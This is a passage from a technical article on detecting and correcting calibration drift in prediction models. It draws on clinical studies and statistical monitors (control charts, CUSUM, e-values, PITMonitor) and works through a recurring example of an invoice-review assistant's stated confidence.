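Over the period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent. By the odds formula, that drop alone would mean that patients with a stated risk of 20 percent had an actual risk of about 16.5 percent. Davis and colleagues found that changes in the event rate were strongly associated with the growing overprediction, while changes in the relationship between patients' characteristics and kidney injury coincided with differences between the models. Patients also became older and more often had a history of cancer or diabetes, so at least three of the causes were probably acting at the same time.

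The researchers then repeated the design for deaths within 30 days of admission. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) describes seven models built on 2006 admissions and tested on admissions from 2007 to 2013. Calibration remained stable for the neural network and declined for the other six. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that covers both studies, reports that changes in case mix affected the neural network, the random forest and one kind of penalized regression less than the other models. This fits the calculation for the band with routine bills and contracts. A simple regression can be right on average but wrong about particular groups, and its errors stop cancelling when the groups change in size. A more flexible model can fit each group more closely, so those changes should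 affect it less.

The researchers in these studies applied the models to past records, so nobody acted on the predictions. Kopanitsa instead followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. The systems made roughly 1.8 million predictions in total, and nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The table shows each measure at validation, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

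| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: outcome risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration clearly changed before ranking did. An operator watching only the AUROC would have seen a drop of 0.01 in the first six months, while the slope fell by 0.13. Kopanitsa describes this order as a general pattern, but system D does not fit it well. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while its slope of 0.95 was still compatible with 1.

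System A's intercept fell from 0.02 to −0.36, which would normally indicate that the system overstated risk. But if the regression estimated the intercept together with the slope, the later figures mean that system A overstated risks above about 22 percent and understated lower ones. Only about 9 percent of its patients deteriorated, so most patients probably had predicted risks below 22 percent.

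Kopanitsa also found that calibration was worse in months when more inputs, such as recent vital signs or laboratory results, were missing or late, but had little relation to patients' demographics. Counting missing fields may therefore be a simple early check that needs no outcome data. But these are correlations from four anonymous systems, analysed by one author. Systems A and B, which drifted most, were also the two that prompted ward staff to escalate care or respond to alerts, so label feedback may account for part of their apparent overconfidence.

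Drift does not always do much harm. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues trained models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals, using data on about 370,000 cases in total, and tested them on later years, up to 2021. AUROCs did not differ significantly between years. At the community hospital, calibration for sepsis and delirium worsened at higher predicted risks. At the heart and diabetes hospital, it worsened slightly for sepsis. The kidney-injury models stayed calibrated, even though kidney injury rose from 14.6 to 17.6 percent of cases at the community hospital. The patients' records presumably reflected the higher risk, so the predictions rose with it.

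The researchers suspect that the difference between conditions comes from how each was labeled. The labels for sepsis and delirium came from codes that hospital staff assigned at discharge, and coding habits change, whereas the labels for kidney injury came from a fixed rule based on laboratory values. To check whether case numbers or prevalence explained the difference instead, the researchers reduced both for kidney injury to resemble the other conditions. They still found no drift, which supports their suspicion but does not test it directly.

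To measure whether the drift mattered, they calculated each model's net benefit:

net benefit = share of true alerts − share of false alerts × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the risk at which the model raises an alert. Net benefit did not change significantly between years for any model, and the researchers conclude that the drift did not affect clinical usefulness. But at the community hospital, the sepsis model's alerts rose from 11.9 to 17.2 per hundred patients between 2018 and 2021 while the share of patients with sepsis stayed at 1.7 percent, so nearly all the additional alerts must have been false.

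The extra false alerts hardly affected net benefit because the alert threshold was 2.67 percent, at which the formula treats a missed case as 36 times as bad as a false alert. Five extra false alerts per hundred patients therefore count as much as 0.14 missed cases. Nurses who answer the alerts might weigh them differently. The study comes partly from Dedalus HealthCare, which develops the models, though it reports the rise in alerts openly. It is good evidence that a model can still be useful after its calibration curve shifts, but an operator should also count how many decisions the shift changes.

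### Checks that separate the causes

Several causes can produce the same gap between stated confidence and human agreement in a confidence band, so the operator has to keep some things fixed while the rest vary. It can start by storing a few hundred past invoices with all the inputs the assistant received, including retrieved documents, and the recommendations and confidence it gave. Rerunning these cases through the current system shows whether the system itself has changed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends doing this whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or generation settings change, and perhaps quarterly during long projects. Scheduled reruns are essential with a rented model because the provider may not announce its updates.

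*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes comparing two versions by the share of frozen cases on which they choose different outcomes. Each changed outcome identifies a case to inspect, though the new version may be correcting an old mistake. This measure misses changes in stated confidence that don't alter the outcome. If an update raises the stated confidence from 90 to 96 percent on every invoice but leaves the recommendations the same, the share of changed outcomes is zero. The operator should therefore compare the stated confidences as well.

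An unchanged model can still give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer on 2.8 and 7.0 percent of repeated questions. In a study that Guan and colleagues cite, GPT-4 changed 25.5 percent of its answers to radiology questions after several months. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough. An operator can measure its own background rate of changed answers by running the frozen set twice on the same day.

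The operator tests the reviewers by mixing old recommendations into their ordinary work without showing the earlier verdicts. Since the recommendations are the same, any systematic change in the verdicts comes from the reviewers or the rules. This check needs fewer cases than comparing two separate months. Suppose reviewers accepted 93 of 100 recommendations last year and accept 84 of the same 100 now, with ten verdicts changing to disagreement and one changing to agreement. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.2 percent of the time. If the underlying agreement rate had not changed, two separate samples of 100 would differ by at least this much about 4.6 percent of the time. The operator cannot tell from this check whether the old or the new verdicts are right, so a senior accountant should look at the ones that changed.

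Comparing agreement within case types shows how much of a change in overall agreement comes from the case mix. The operator takes this month's agreement rate for each type and averages the rates using last month's proportions. In the band that fell from 95.2 to 89.6 percent, the result is again 95.2 percent, so the whole fall came from the mix. If agreement on contracts had also dropped from 70 to 60 percent, the band would have fallen to 86.6 percent and the average at the old proportions would be 94.2 percent, so the mix would not explain one point of the fall.

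If the provider lets customers choose between model versions, the company can run the old and new versions on the same invoices. Because there are only two possible recommendations, reviewers need to check only the invoices on which the versions disagree to learn which is right more often. To compare calibration, the company also needs verdicts on a random sample of the invoices on which they agree. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests automatic gates that block an update until it meets set standards. These gates work only for updates the customer can refuse, so they can't stop silent ones.

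These four checks can't distinguish among a changed base rate, a changed link between inputs and outcomes, and the effects of acting on recommendations. The last column of the table lists evidence that can.

| What changed | Re-score frozen cases | Re-review frozen recommendations | Compare within case types | Compare model versions | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | No change | No change | Gaps stay the same | Both drift | Proportions of case types have moved |
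| Base rate | No change | No change | Gaps change in most types | Both drift | Gaps for "pay" and "refuse" move in opposite directions |
| Link between inputs and outcomes | No change | No change | Gaps change in the affected types | Both drift, unless one learned from recent data | Errors share a recognizable feature |
| Model, prompt or confidence format | Answers or confidences change | No change | Gaps change in many types | Versions differ, if the model is the cause | Drift starts on one date, often with a jump in a band's volume |
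| Reviewers, rules or labels | No change | Verdicts change, unless only outcome labels did | Gaps change where the new standard applies | Both drift | Start date matches a new reviewer, rule or coding practice |
| Outcomes, because people act on recommendations | No change | No change | Gaps measured against outcomes change | Both drift | Gaps appear only where people act, and verdicts stay the same |

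## Repeated checks and false alarms

Drift can begin in any week, so an operator has to keep checking, and each check can raise a false alarm by chance. Suppose an assistant's calibration never changes, and the operator tests it on a new random sample each month with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. With weekly tests, it is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 percent, and the operator should expect two or three false alarms a year. Farran (2026) notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample will raise a false alarm if an operator applies it often enough. Staff have to investigate each alarm, and after several false ones they may ignore a real one.

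### False alarms and detection delay

The false-alarm rate is how often a monitoring method raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Detection delay is the time, or the number of reviews, between a real change and the alarm. Suppose the assistant states 95 percent confidence for every recommendation in one band, and reviewers check 50 random recommendations from that band each week. They agree with 95 percent until something changes and agreement falls to 90 percent. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when reviewers reject more than a set number in one week.

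| Alarm when reviewers reject | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the fall to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more of 50 | 26 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 7 or more | 85 weeks | 4.4 weeks |
| 8 or more | 314 weeks | 8.2 weeks |

Raising the limit from six to eight rejections a week makes false alarms about 12 times rarer but triples the delay in detecting a real drop in agreement. Good and bad weeks overlap: reviewers reject six or more cases in 4 percent of weeks when agreement is 95 percent, and fewer than six in 62 percent of weeks when it is 90 percent. A higher limit therefore triggers fewer alarms at both levels of agreement. To reduce false alarms without lengthening the delay, or shorten the delay without adding false alarms, the company has to review more cases or combine evidence from several weeks.

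### Rolling windows

The most obvious way to combine weeks is a rolling window. The operator keeps the most recent reviews, say 200, and each week adds 50 new ones and drops the oldest 50. They then recompute the calibration gap or ECE and raise an alarm if it exceeds a set tolerance. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* presents a design for a hospital bedside system that uses a similar rule. The system computes ECE over recent predictions whose outcomes are known, compares it with the ECE from validation, and recalibrates if the recent ECE stays higher.

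With a window of 200 reviews, a test of a stated 95 percent confidence at the 5 percent significance level raises an alarm when agreement drops below about 92 percent. If agreement falls to 90 percent, the window still contains reviews from before the fall, so its expected agreement rate is 93.75 percent after one week, 92.5 after two and 91.25 after three. A window of 50 reviews contains none of these after a week, but its alarm threshold is about 89 percent, so it would miss the fall more often than not. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes the same trade-off for hospital patients with COVID-19, where small windows followed changes quickly but could contain too few patients to fit a model. The researchers chose a window of 2,000 patients.

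Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm, even when the windows overlap. A year contains 13 four-week windows that don't overlap, and testing each at the 5 percent level gives a 49 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Testing the windows in between can only increase that chance. Small samples also inflate ECE, so a window of 200 cases will usually have a higher ECE than a validation set of thousands, even without drift. The operator can set the tolerance for an ECE rule by running the simulation described earlier on the window's own cases.

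### Control charts on the gap

Control charts, long used to monitor factory production, can also be used to monitor calibration. The operator plots each week's gap and raises an alarm when the gap is more than three standard errors from its expected value. With 50 reviews and a stated 95 percent, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/50), or 3.1 points, so the limits are 9.2 points either way. A gap that large requires at least eight rejections, as shown in the last row of the table above.

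This chart can detect only overconfidence in such a band, because its limit for underconfidence corresponds to an agreement rate of 104 percent, which no sample can reach. The usual three-standard-error rule assumes that results follow a normal curve. If they did, the chart would falsely signal overconfidence in 0.13 percent of weeks. The actual figure here is 0.32 percent, because rejections are rare and their weekly counts are skewed.

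A chart that considers each week alone also wastes information, since five moderately bad weeks in a row would not trigger it. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) corrects this by carrying part of the past forward:

new average = 0.2 × this week's gap + 0.8 × old average

Once the chart has run for a while, the standard error of this average is a third of the weekly one, so the limits narrow to 3.1 points. If agreement falls by 5 points, then without random variation the average rises to 1.0 points in the first week, 1.8 in the second and 3.4 in the fifth. Giving the latest week more weight would make sudden large changes easier to detect, but small persistent ones harder.

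Control charts can also track a system's inputs. Guan and colleagues describe a study that used such charts to detect changes in the features of radiology images, but these charts miss the same problems as other monitors that need no verdicts.

### The calibration CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running score of the evidence for a particular change. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, developed a version for calibration that needs only the stated probabilities and the results, without access to the model. The operator first chooses the change it wants to detect, as a factor δ that multiplies the odds of agreement. For each verdict on a recommendation with stated confidence p, it then updates the score:

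new score = max(0, old score + w)
w = ln(δ / (δp + 1 − p)) if the reviewer agrees
w = ln(1 / (δp + 1 − p)) if the reviewer disagrees

The weight w is the logarithm of the ratio of the verdict's probability if the change has happened to its probability if the stated confidence is still accurate. When δ is below 1, agreements lower the score and disagreements raise it. The chart raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit. A second parameter can stretch or compress the log-odds, so the chart can also detect stated figures that are too extreme or not extreme enough.

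A fall from 95 to 90 percent changes the odds of agreement from 19 to 9, so δ is 9/19, or 0.47. This is close to the halving of the odds that earlier researchers treated as a meaningful change when they monitored surgeons' results. An agreement then contributes −0.054 and a disagreement +0.693. While agreement stays at 95 percent, the score loses 0.017 per review on average and remains near zero. After the fall, it rises:

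average gain per review = 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = 0.0207

A limit of 5.34 produces a false alarm about once in 315 weeks, the same as the control chart. Climbing from 0 to 5.34 at this rate of 0.0207 per review takes about 258 reviews, or 5.2 weeks at 50 reviews a week. The actual average is shorter because the score cannot fall below zero when the first few verdicts are agreements. Accounting for this floor and for the last disagreement overshooting the limit gives about 223 reviews, or 4.5 weeks. The control chart takes 8.2 weeks to detect the same fall at the same false-alarm rate. These are averages, and an unlucky run of verdicts can double the delay.

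The chart is much slower to detect changes smaller than the one it was designed for. If agreement falls only to 93 percent, the average change in the score per review is still slightly negative, so the score crosses the limit only when disagreements happen to cluster. It takes roughly 20 weeks for that to happen. An operator that cares about a two-point fall would do better with a δ closer to 1, though the chart would then take longer to detect the larger fall.

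The fixed limit works here because every recommendation has the same stated confidence. With varying confidences, a fixed limit would make the chance of a false alarm vary too, so Franck and colleagues recompute the limit at each step. They simulate thousands of verdicts from the latest stated confidences, add the resulting weights to thousands of simulated scores, and set the limit so that a chosen share of the scores exceeds it. Only the scores below the limit continue to the next step. This keeps the chance of a false alarm about the same at every step.

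Franck and colleagues simulated stated probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, with one case at each time point, and set their chart to average 200 time points between false alarms. The actual averages were between 205 and 234. When the true odds were double or half the stated odds, the chart took an average of 37 or 38 time points to raise an alarm. Those delays are far shorter than 223 reviews mainly because Franck and colleagues accepted far more false alarms. At 50 reviews a week, a false alarm every 200 reviews would mean one every four weeks.

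Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on a neural network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in small photographs. They trained and recalibrated the network without any pictures of birds or planes, then ran the chart on 3,500 more pictures without either, and it raised no alarm. When birds and planes began to make up half of the pictures, it raised an alarm at the 33rd new picture. This is one run with an abrupt and severe change, and new kinds of invoice would probably arrive more gradually. They also ran four versions of the chart on these pictures, each designed to detect a different kind of miscalibration, and only two raised an alarm. An operator that doesn't know which error to expect should therefore run several charts and allow for the extra false alarms.

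Drift-detection software often includes the same kind of chart, called the Page–Hinkley test. According to Franck and colleagues, the software usually compares each result with the average of all results so far, while quality engineers use a fixed target or an average from an earlier period. If agreement falls slowly, the running average falls with it, so the comparison understates the drift.

### Calibration curves that update themselves

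A CUSUM alarm does not show which confidence levels have become inaccurate. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, update a calibration curve after each new outcome and use it to measure the current error. The curve converts stated confidence into an estimated agreement rate, like the intercept-and-slope regression described earlier.

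To update the curve, they use online stochastic gradient descent, which moves the curve's parameters a small step towards each new result. In a simple version with two parameters, the update is

new intercept = old intercept + step size × (result − curve's estimate)
new slope = old slope + step size × (result − curve's estimate) × log-odds of stated confidence

Suppose the curve starts on the diagonal, the step size is 0.01, and a reviewer rejects a recommendation made with 97 percent confidence. The result is 0 and the estimate was 0.97, so the intercept drops to −0.010 and the slope to 0.966. The curve now converts a stated 97 percent to 96.6 percent. An agreement would have moved it about a thirtieth as much in the other direction. With a larger step size, the curve adjusts to changes sooner but jumps more after each rejection.

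The operator then tracks the distance between stated confidence and the curve. Davis and colleagues look for an increase in this distance using a window whose length adapts to the data. ADWIN, a widely used method of this type, repeatedly splits its window of recent results into an older and a newer part. If their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the system is stable and shrinks after a change.

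When Davis and colleagues' system raises an alarm, it also supplies a window of recent cases for refitting the model. In their simulations, most cases in these windows came from after the drift began. This is a practical advantage over a CUSUM chart, because refitting on a mixture of old and new cases corrects only part of the error. Davis and colleagues designed the method for predictions from many types of model, although Franck and colleagues describe it as applicable only to logistic regression models.

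The method still does not limit false alarms over a long period. Farran points out that ADWIN's guarantee applies to a single window, while the number of comparisons keeps growing as data arrive.

### Betting against stability

Tests based on e-values remain valid however often the operator looks. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets before each verdict that agreement has fallen from 95 to 90 percent. An agreement multiplies the money by 0.90/0.95, or 0.947, and a disagreement multiplies it by 0.10/0.05, or 2. If agreement is still 95 percent, the average multiplier is

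0.95 × 0.947 + 0.05 × 2 = 1

so the gambler can expect no gain. The money is an e-value, which is a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. Ville's inequality, from 1939, shows that a gambler in this position has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α dollars. With α at 5 percent, the operator raises an alarm at $20. It can look after every verdict and continue for as long as it likes, and the chance of ever having a false alarm is still no more than 5 percent.

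The logarithms of the two multipliers are −0.054 and 0.693, the same as the CUSUM weights. The CUSUM chart is equivalent to a series of bets in which the gambler's money is topped up to $1 whenever it falls below that amount. The top-ups help the chart detect a late change, but they also mean it will eventually raise a false alarm.

Without fresh money, the gambler takes much longer to reach $20 when agreement falls later. If agreement falls to 90 percent at the start, the gambler reaches $20 after about 145 reviews, or three weeks. If it falls after a stable year of 2,600 reviews, the gambler has already lost almost everything and needs about 42 weeks just to get back to $1.

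Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, developed bets of this kind for weather forecasts. Their example is a forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test at that point is invalid because the forecaster chose when to stop after seeing the data. A test after the full year may miss the bias, because an opposite bias in the second half can cancel it out. With e-values, the forecaster can reject calibration as soon as the money reaches the limit. The e-value does not identify the kind of error, but *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) suggests plotting it over time to find periods to examine more closely.

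### PITMonitor

Farran's method, PITMonitor, is designed to detect a change whose time and kind are unknown. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the forecast gave to results at or below the one that occurred. If a model gives a 30 percent chance to temperatures up to 12 degrees and the actual temperature is 12, the PIT is 0.30. Accurate forecasts produce PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each type of miscalibration produces a different uneven pattern.

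For each new result, PITMonitor does the following:

1. It ranks the new PIT among all the PITs so far and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
2. It bets on where this number will fall, using a histogram of where earlier ones fell. The payoff is the height of the histogram at the actual number.
3. It multiplies the payoff into a combined total for bets that started at different times, and raises an alarm if the total reaches 1/α.

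Spreading the money over many starting times reduces the harm from early losses. The bet that starts at result number τ receives a share 1/(τ(τ + 1)) of the original dollar. These shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies, and Farran proves that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. But later bets receive very little. Under this scheme, an invoice gambler who started at review 2,601 would have about a seven-millionth of a dollar. Turning that into $20 would take around 900 reviews at 90 percent agreement, or 18 weeks, although other bets that started at about the same time would shorten this.

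Farran compared PITMonitor with seven detectors from river, an open-source library, on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 results before a change and 2,500 after it. The table shows PITMonitor and the three river detectors with the fewest false alarms. Each cell on the right gives the share of streams in which the method detected the change, followed by the average delay, measured in results.

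| Method | Streams with a false alarm | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Local, expanding change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |

Each method stopped at its first alarm, so a false alarm prevented it from detecting the real change. PITMonitor's two percentages add up to 100, so it detected the change in every stream where it hadn't already raised a false alarm. The other four detectors raised false alarms in more than 90 percent of streams, with the Page–Hinkley test at 99.6 percent. Farran ran all seven methods with their default settings, so the high rates are a reason to set the limits for one's own data rather than evidence that the methods cannot work.

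The local change affected only some kinds of input at first and spread in three stages. PITMonitor took an average of 1,919 results to detect it, so its typical alarm came in the last stage. At 50 reviews a week, collecting that many results would take about 38 weeks. For the invoice company, a comparable change would begin with construction contracts and spread to other customers.

ADWIN did better than PITMonitor on every measure in the table. PITMonitor's advantage is that its guarantee on false alarms holds over unlimited time, while ADWIN's 0.9 percent chance of a false alarm applies only to the 2,500 results before the change. At 50 reviews a week, 2,500 results take almost a year. If ADWIN's false alarms continued at the same rate, the chance of having had one would take more than five years to reach 5 percent. The guarantee therefore matters less for a company with few reviews. A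 better reason to choose PITMonitor is that it monitors calibration, while detectors that track errors can miss a rise in stated confidence that leaves accuracy the same.

PITMonitor also becomes less sensitive after a long stable period, because its histogram has adapted to stable results. Its evidence of a change also fades as new results become part of the comparison group, so it may never detect a change that it misses within a certain time. Farran suggests resetting the histogram periodically. The method can also raise an alarm when calibration improves. Its guarantee assumes that PITs are independent and follow one stable pattern before the change.

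### Change and standing miscalibration

PITMonitor raises an alarm when calibration changes, and Farran designed it to ignore constant miscalibration. If the invoice assistant has stated 97 percent confidence in its top band since launch and reviewers have always agreed 93 percent of the time, PITMonitor has at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising an alarm. ADWIN compares new results with old ones, so it also misses a constant error, as does a Page–Hinkley test with a running average. The adaptive window of Davis and colleagues checks for an increase in calibration error, so it too could miss an error present from the start.

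The calibration CUSUM chart and the e-values of Arnold and colleagues test the stated confidence itself. A gambler who bet that the agreement rate was 93 percent, not the stated 97, would reach $20 after about 150 reviews of the top band. When Franck and colleagues applied their chart to the neural network's raw scores, which were miscalibrated from the start, the chart's score rose continuously.

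An operator needs to both audit calibration and monitor for change, and it should audit first. Otherwise, a year without alarms may only mean that the error has been stable. To watch for new gaps when it already knows of one, the operator can use the audited agreement rate in the CUSUM chart in place of the stated confidence. That rate has to be precise. If an audit gives 95 percent when the true rate is 93, the chart in the example will raise a false alarm about every 20 weeks instead of every 315.

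### Adapting the methods to reviewers' verdicts

PITMonitor's tests used predictions of a quantity that could take many values. A verdict can take only two, so its PIT needs a random number. For a stated confidence of 95 percent, the operator draws a number between 0.05 and 1 if the reviewer agrees, and between 0 and 0.05 if not. These numbers are evenly spread if reviewers agree 95 percent of the time. If agreement falls to 90 percent, twice as many lie below 0.05. The random draws add noise, and a verdict carries less information than a temperature, so Farran's delays are probably too short for invoices. The CUSUM chart and the gambler's direct bets use the verdicts themselves, so they avoid that noise.

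Detection takes longer when there are fewer reviews. If the company divides its 50 weekly reviews equally among four groups of customers and keeps a CUSUM chart for each, a fall in agreement from 95 to 90 percent in one group takes about 18 weeks to detect instead of 4.5. A single chart for all the groups would be no better, because only a quarter of the reviews would raise the score, by an average of 0.0207 each, while the rest would lower it by 0.017, so the score would tend to fall. A reasonable compromise is one chart for all reviews and one for each of the two or three groups that matter most. The company should also spread each week's sample over several people, since a week of reviews by one strict person could cause a false alarm with any of these methods.

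Late reviews, like late outcomes, can look like drift if reviewers settle simple invoices first. If disputed invoices take three weeks, the company can avoid this by adding each week's sample only when all its verdicts are in, which adds three weeks to the delay. Kopanitsa recommends rolling checks of the calibration slope or intercept and argues that these checks can use partial or delayed results if the operator plans for them.

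Late results can also affect an e-value test's guarantee against false alarms. Forecasts issued before earlier results are known may share the same undetected error, so their results can't be treated as independent. When results arrive k steps late, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* raises the alarm limit from 1/α to e × ln(k)/α, where e is about 2.718. With weekly steps, a four-week lag and α at 5 percent, the e-value would have to reach about 75 instead of 20.

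## Correcting the confidence and deciding what skips review

Once an operator has ruled out a stricter reviewer or a software fault, it can recalibrate the confidence using a rule fitted on reviewed cases, without changing the assistant. A rule fitted to reviewers' verdicts will also reproduce their mistakes, so an operator that wants the probability of being right should adjust the agreement rates for reviewer error before fitting the rule.

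### From one constant to a free curve

The correction that needs the least data adds one constant to the log-odds of every stated confidence. The operator chooses the constant that makes the mean corrected confidence equal the overall agreement rate. For the invoices, the constant is −0.47, the intercept calculated earlier with the slope fixed at 1.

Temperature scaling also fits a single number, but it multiplies the log-odds by that number, so it changes only the slope. The best multiplier for the invoices is about 0.76. Platt scaling, from 1999, fits both the intercept and the slope. Band-by-band replacement, or histogram binning, substitutes the band's agreement rate for each stated confidence. The table shows what each method does to the four stated confidences, with the bands weighted by volume.

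| Stated | Agreement rate | Constant added | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Band replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 93% | 95% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 90% | 84% | 85% | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| 78% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 76% | 76% |
| 60% | 66% | 48% | 58% | 64% | 66% |

The constant corrects the average but makes the lower bands much worse, because it lowers every figure and the assistant is already underconfident in those bands. A corrected confidence of 48 percent would mean that the assistant should have made the opposite recommendation. Temperature scaling works well in the two large bands but cannot raise the 60 percent figure, because any multiplier below 1 pulls figures towards 50 percent.

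Isotonic regression is more flexible than any of these. It assumes only that agreement never falls as confidence rises, and finds the step function that best fits the verdicts under that assumption. Suppose five narrow confidence bands with equal numbers of reviews have agreement rates of 80, 84, 81, 90 and 95 percent. The 81 is out of order, so the method merges it with the 84 before it, and both bands get 82.5 percent. It repeats this until no step is lower than the one before. In practice, it starts from single cases instead of bands, so the data determine where the steps fall.

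### How small samples mislead each method

All of these methods fit some of the noise in their sample. With 40 randomly chosen invoices, the standard error of the added constant is about 0.5, as large as the constant itself. Platt scaling also fits a slope, which depends on cases at both ends of the range, and most invoices are at the top. With a random sample of 100, the slope's standard error is about 0.3, so a fitted slope of 0.64 would be consistent with a true slope of 1, which needs no correction. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide, adds a penalty that pulls the slope towards 1 and the intercept towards 0, so the data have to be strong enough to justify a correction.

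A stated confidence of exactly 100 percent has infinite log-odds, so adding a constant or applying a multiplier doesn't change it. The operator can replace it with a figure such as 99.5 percent before fitting.

Band replacement is only as accurate as the agreement rate measured in each band. The same guide requires at least ten cases per band, which is too few when agreement is high. Ten reviews from the invoice assistant's top band would contain no disagreements 48 percent of the time, and the method would then wrongly raise the stated confidence from 97 percent to 100.

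This mistake is more common with isotonic regression. If no two invoices share a confidence value, its top step is 100 percent whenever the reviewer accepted the invoice with the highest confidence in the sample. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested the effect of correction on XGBoost, a common type of classifier, using 15 datasets. By its measure, which is based on high confidence in wrong predictions, 6 datasets were risky before any correction, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling.

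Comparisons of the methods mostly favour smooth curves. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, and smooth corrections did better than those that use bands. Their models classify tabular data and images. For verbalized confidence, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted four corrections on half of the answers from two language models with 3 billion parameters and computed ECE on the other half.

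| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

Band replacement did worse than no correction in the last case. Temperature scaling left large errors in the other three, probably because the models were right less than half the time. Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds, which can lower an overconfident figure towards 50 percent but never below it.

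The advantage of Platt scaling shrinks as the sample grows. With the larger fitting sets in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), isotonic regression and band replacement did about as well as Platt scaling, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most, and that 50 labelled answers already helped considerably. Fifty answers can be enough to remove a very large error, but the invoice assistant's gaps are only a few points. Platt scaling with a penalty is the safest choice for a company with 400 reviews, and the company can compare the fitted curve with the band table to see whether the curve misses a bend.

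### Automatic updates during the pandemic

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* tested repeated correction in a setting that changed quickly. Its models predicted whether patients admitted with COVID-19 to a New York hospital group would survive for 28 days. Survival rose from 77.0 percent among the early patients, whose data the researchers used to build and first validate the models, to 89.1 percent among the 25,677 who came later.

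The researchers checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients and moved this window forward 500 patients at a time. They measured it with the integrated calibration index, the average distance between the predicted probabilities and a smooth calibration curve. The system updated the model whenever the index exceeded 0.03, but only after the 28-day outcomes were known. The table gives the index over all the later patients for two of the three models.

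| Update method | Regression model | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.109 |
| Intercept only | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Refit the model with the same inputs | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Refit and choose the inputs again | 0.019 | 0.017 |

Changing one constant removed most of the error, as expected when the main change is that more patients survive. Refitting the whole model added almost nothing. The ranking of patients barely changed, with AUROCs for the regression model between 0.749 and 0.758 under every method. But without the updates, using the models to make decisions would have been worse, over a wide range of thresholds, than the best policy that treats all patients alike.

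The limit of 0.03 was strict for these models. The regression model's index was already 0.047 at its first validation, so it needed correcting before any drift. The researchers chose the limit and the window size by trial and error, and another hospital might need different values. At 400 reviews a month, the invoice company would take five months to fill a window of 2,000, so the company would have to correct less often or accept noisier corrections.

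### What recalibration cannot add

A rule that always gives a higher output for a higher stated confidence keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression and band replacement can lose information because they give the same value to cases that had different stated confidences. Berta and colleagues therefore judge corrections by how they change scores such as the Brier score, which gets worse when a correction discards useful distinctions.

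*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) divides the Brier score into outcome noise, information missing from the stated confidence, and calibration error. Recalibration can reduce only the calibration error. In the paper's example, a model states 80 percent confidence for every answer and is right 80 percent of the time, but all its mistakes confuse minutes with hours. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet anyone who checks the units can predict every error.

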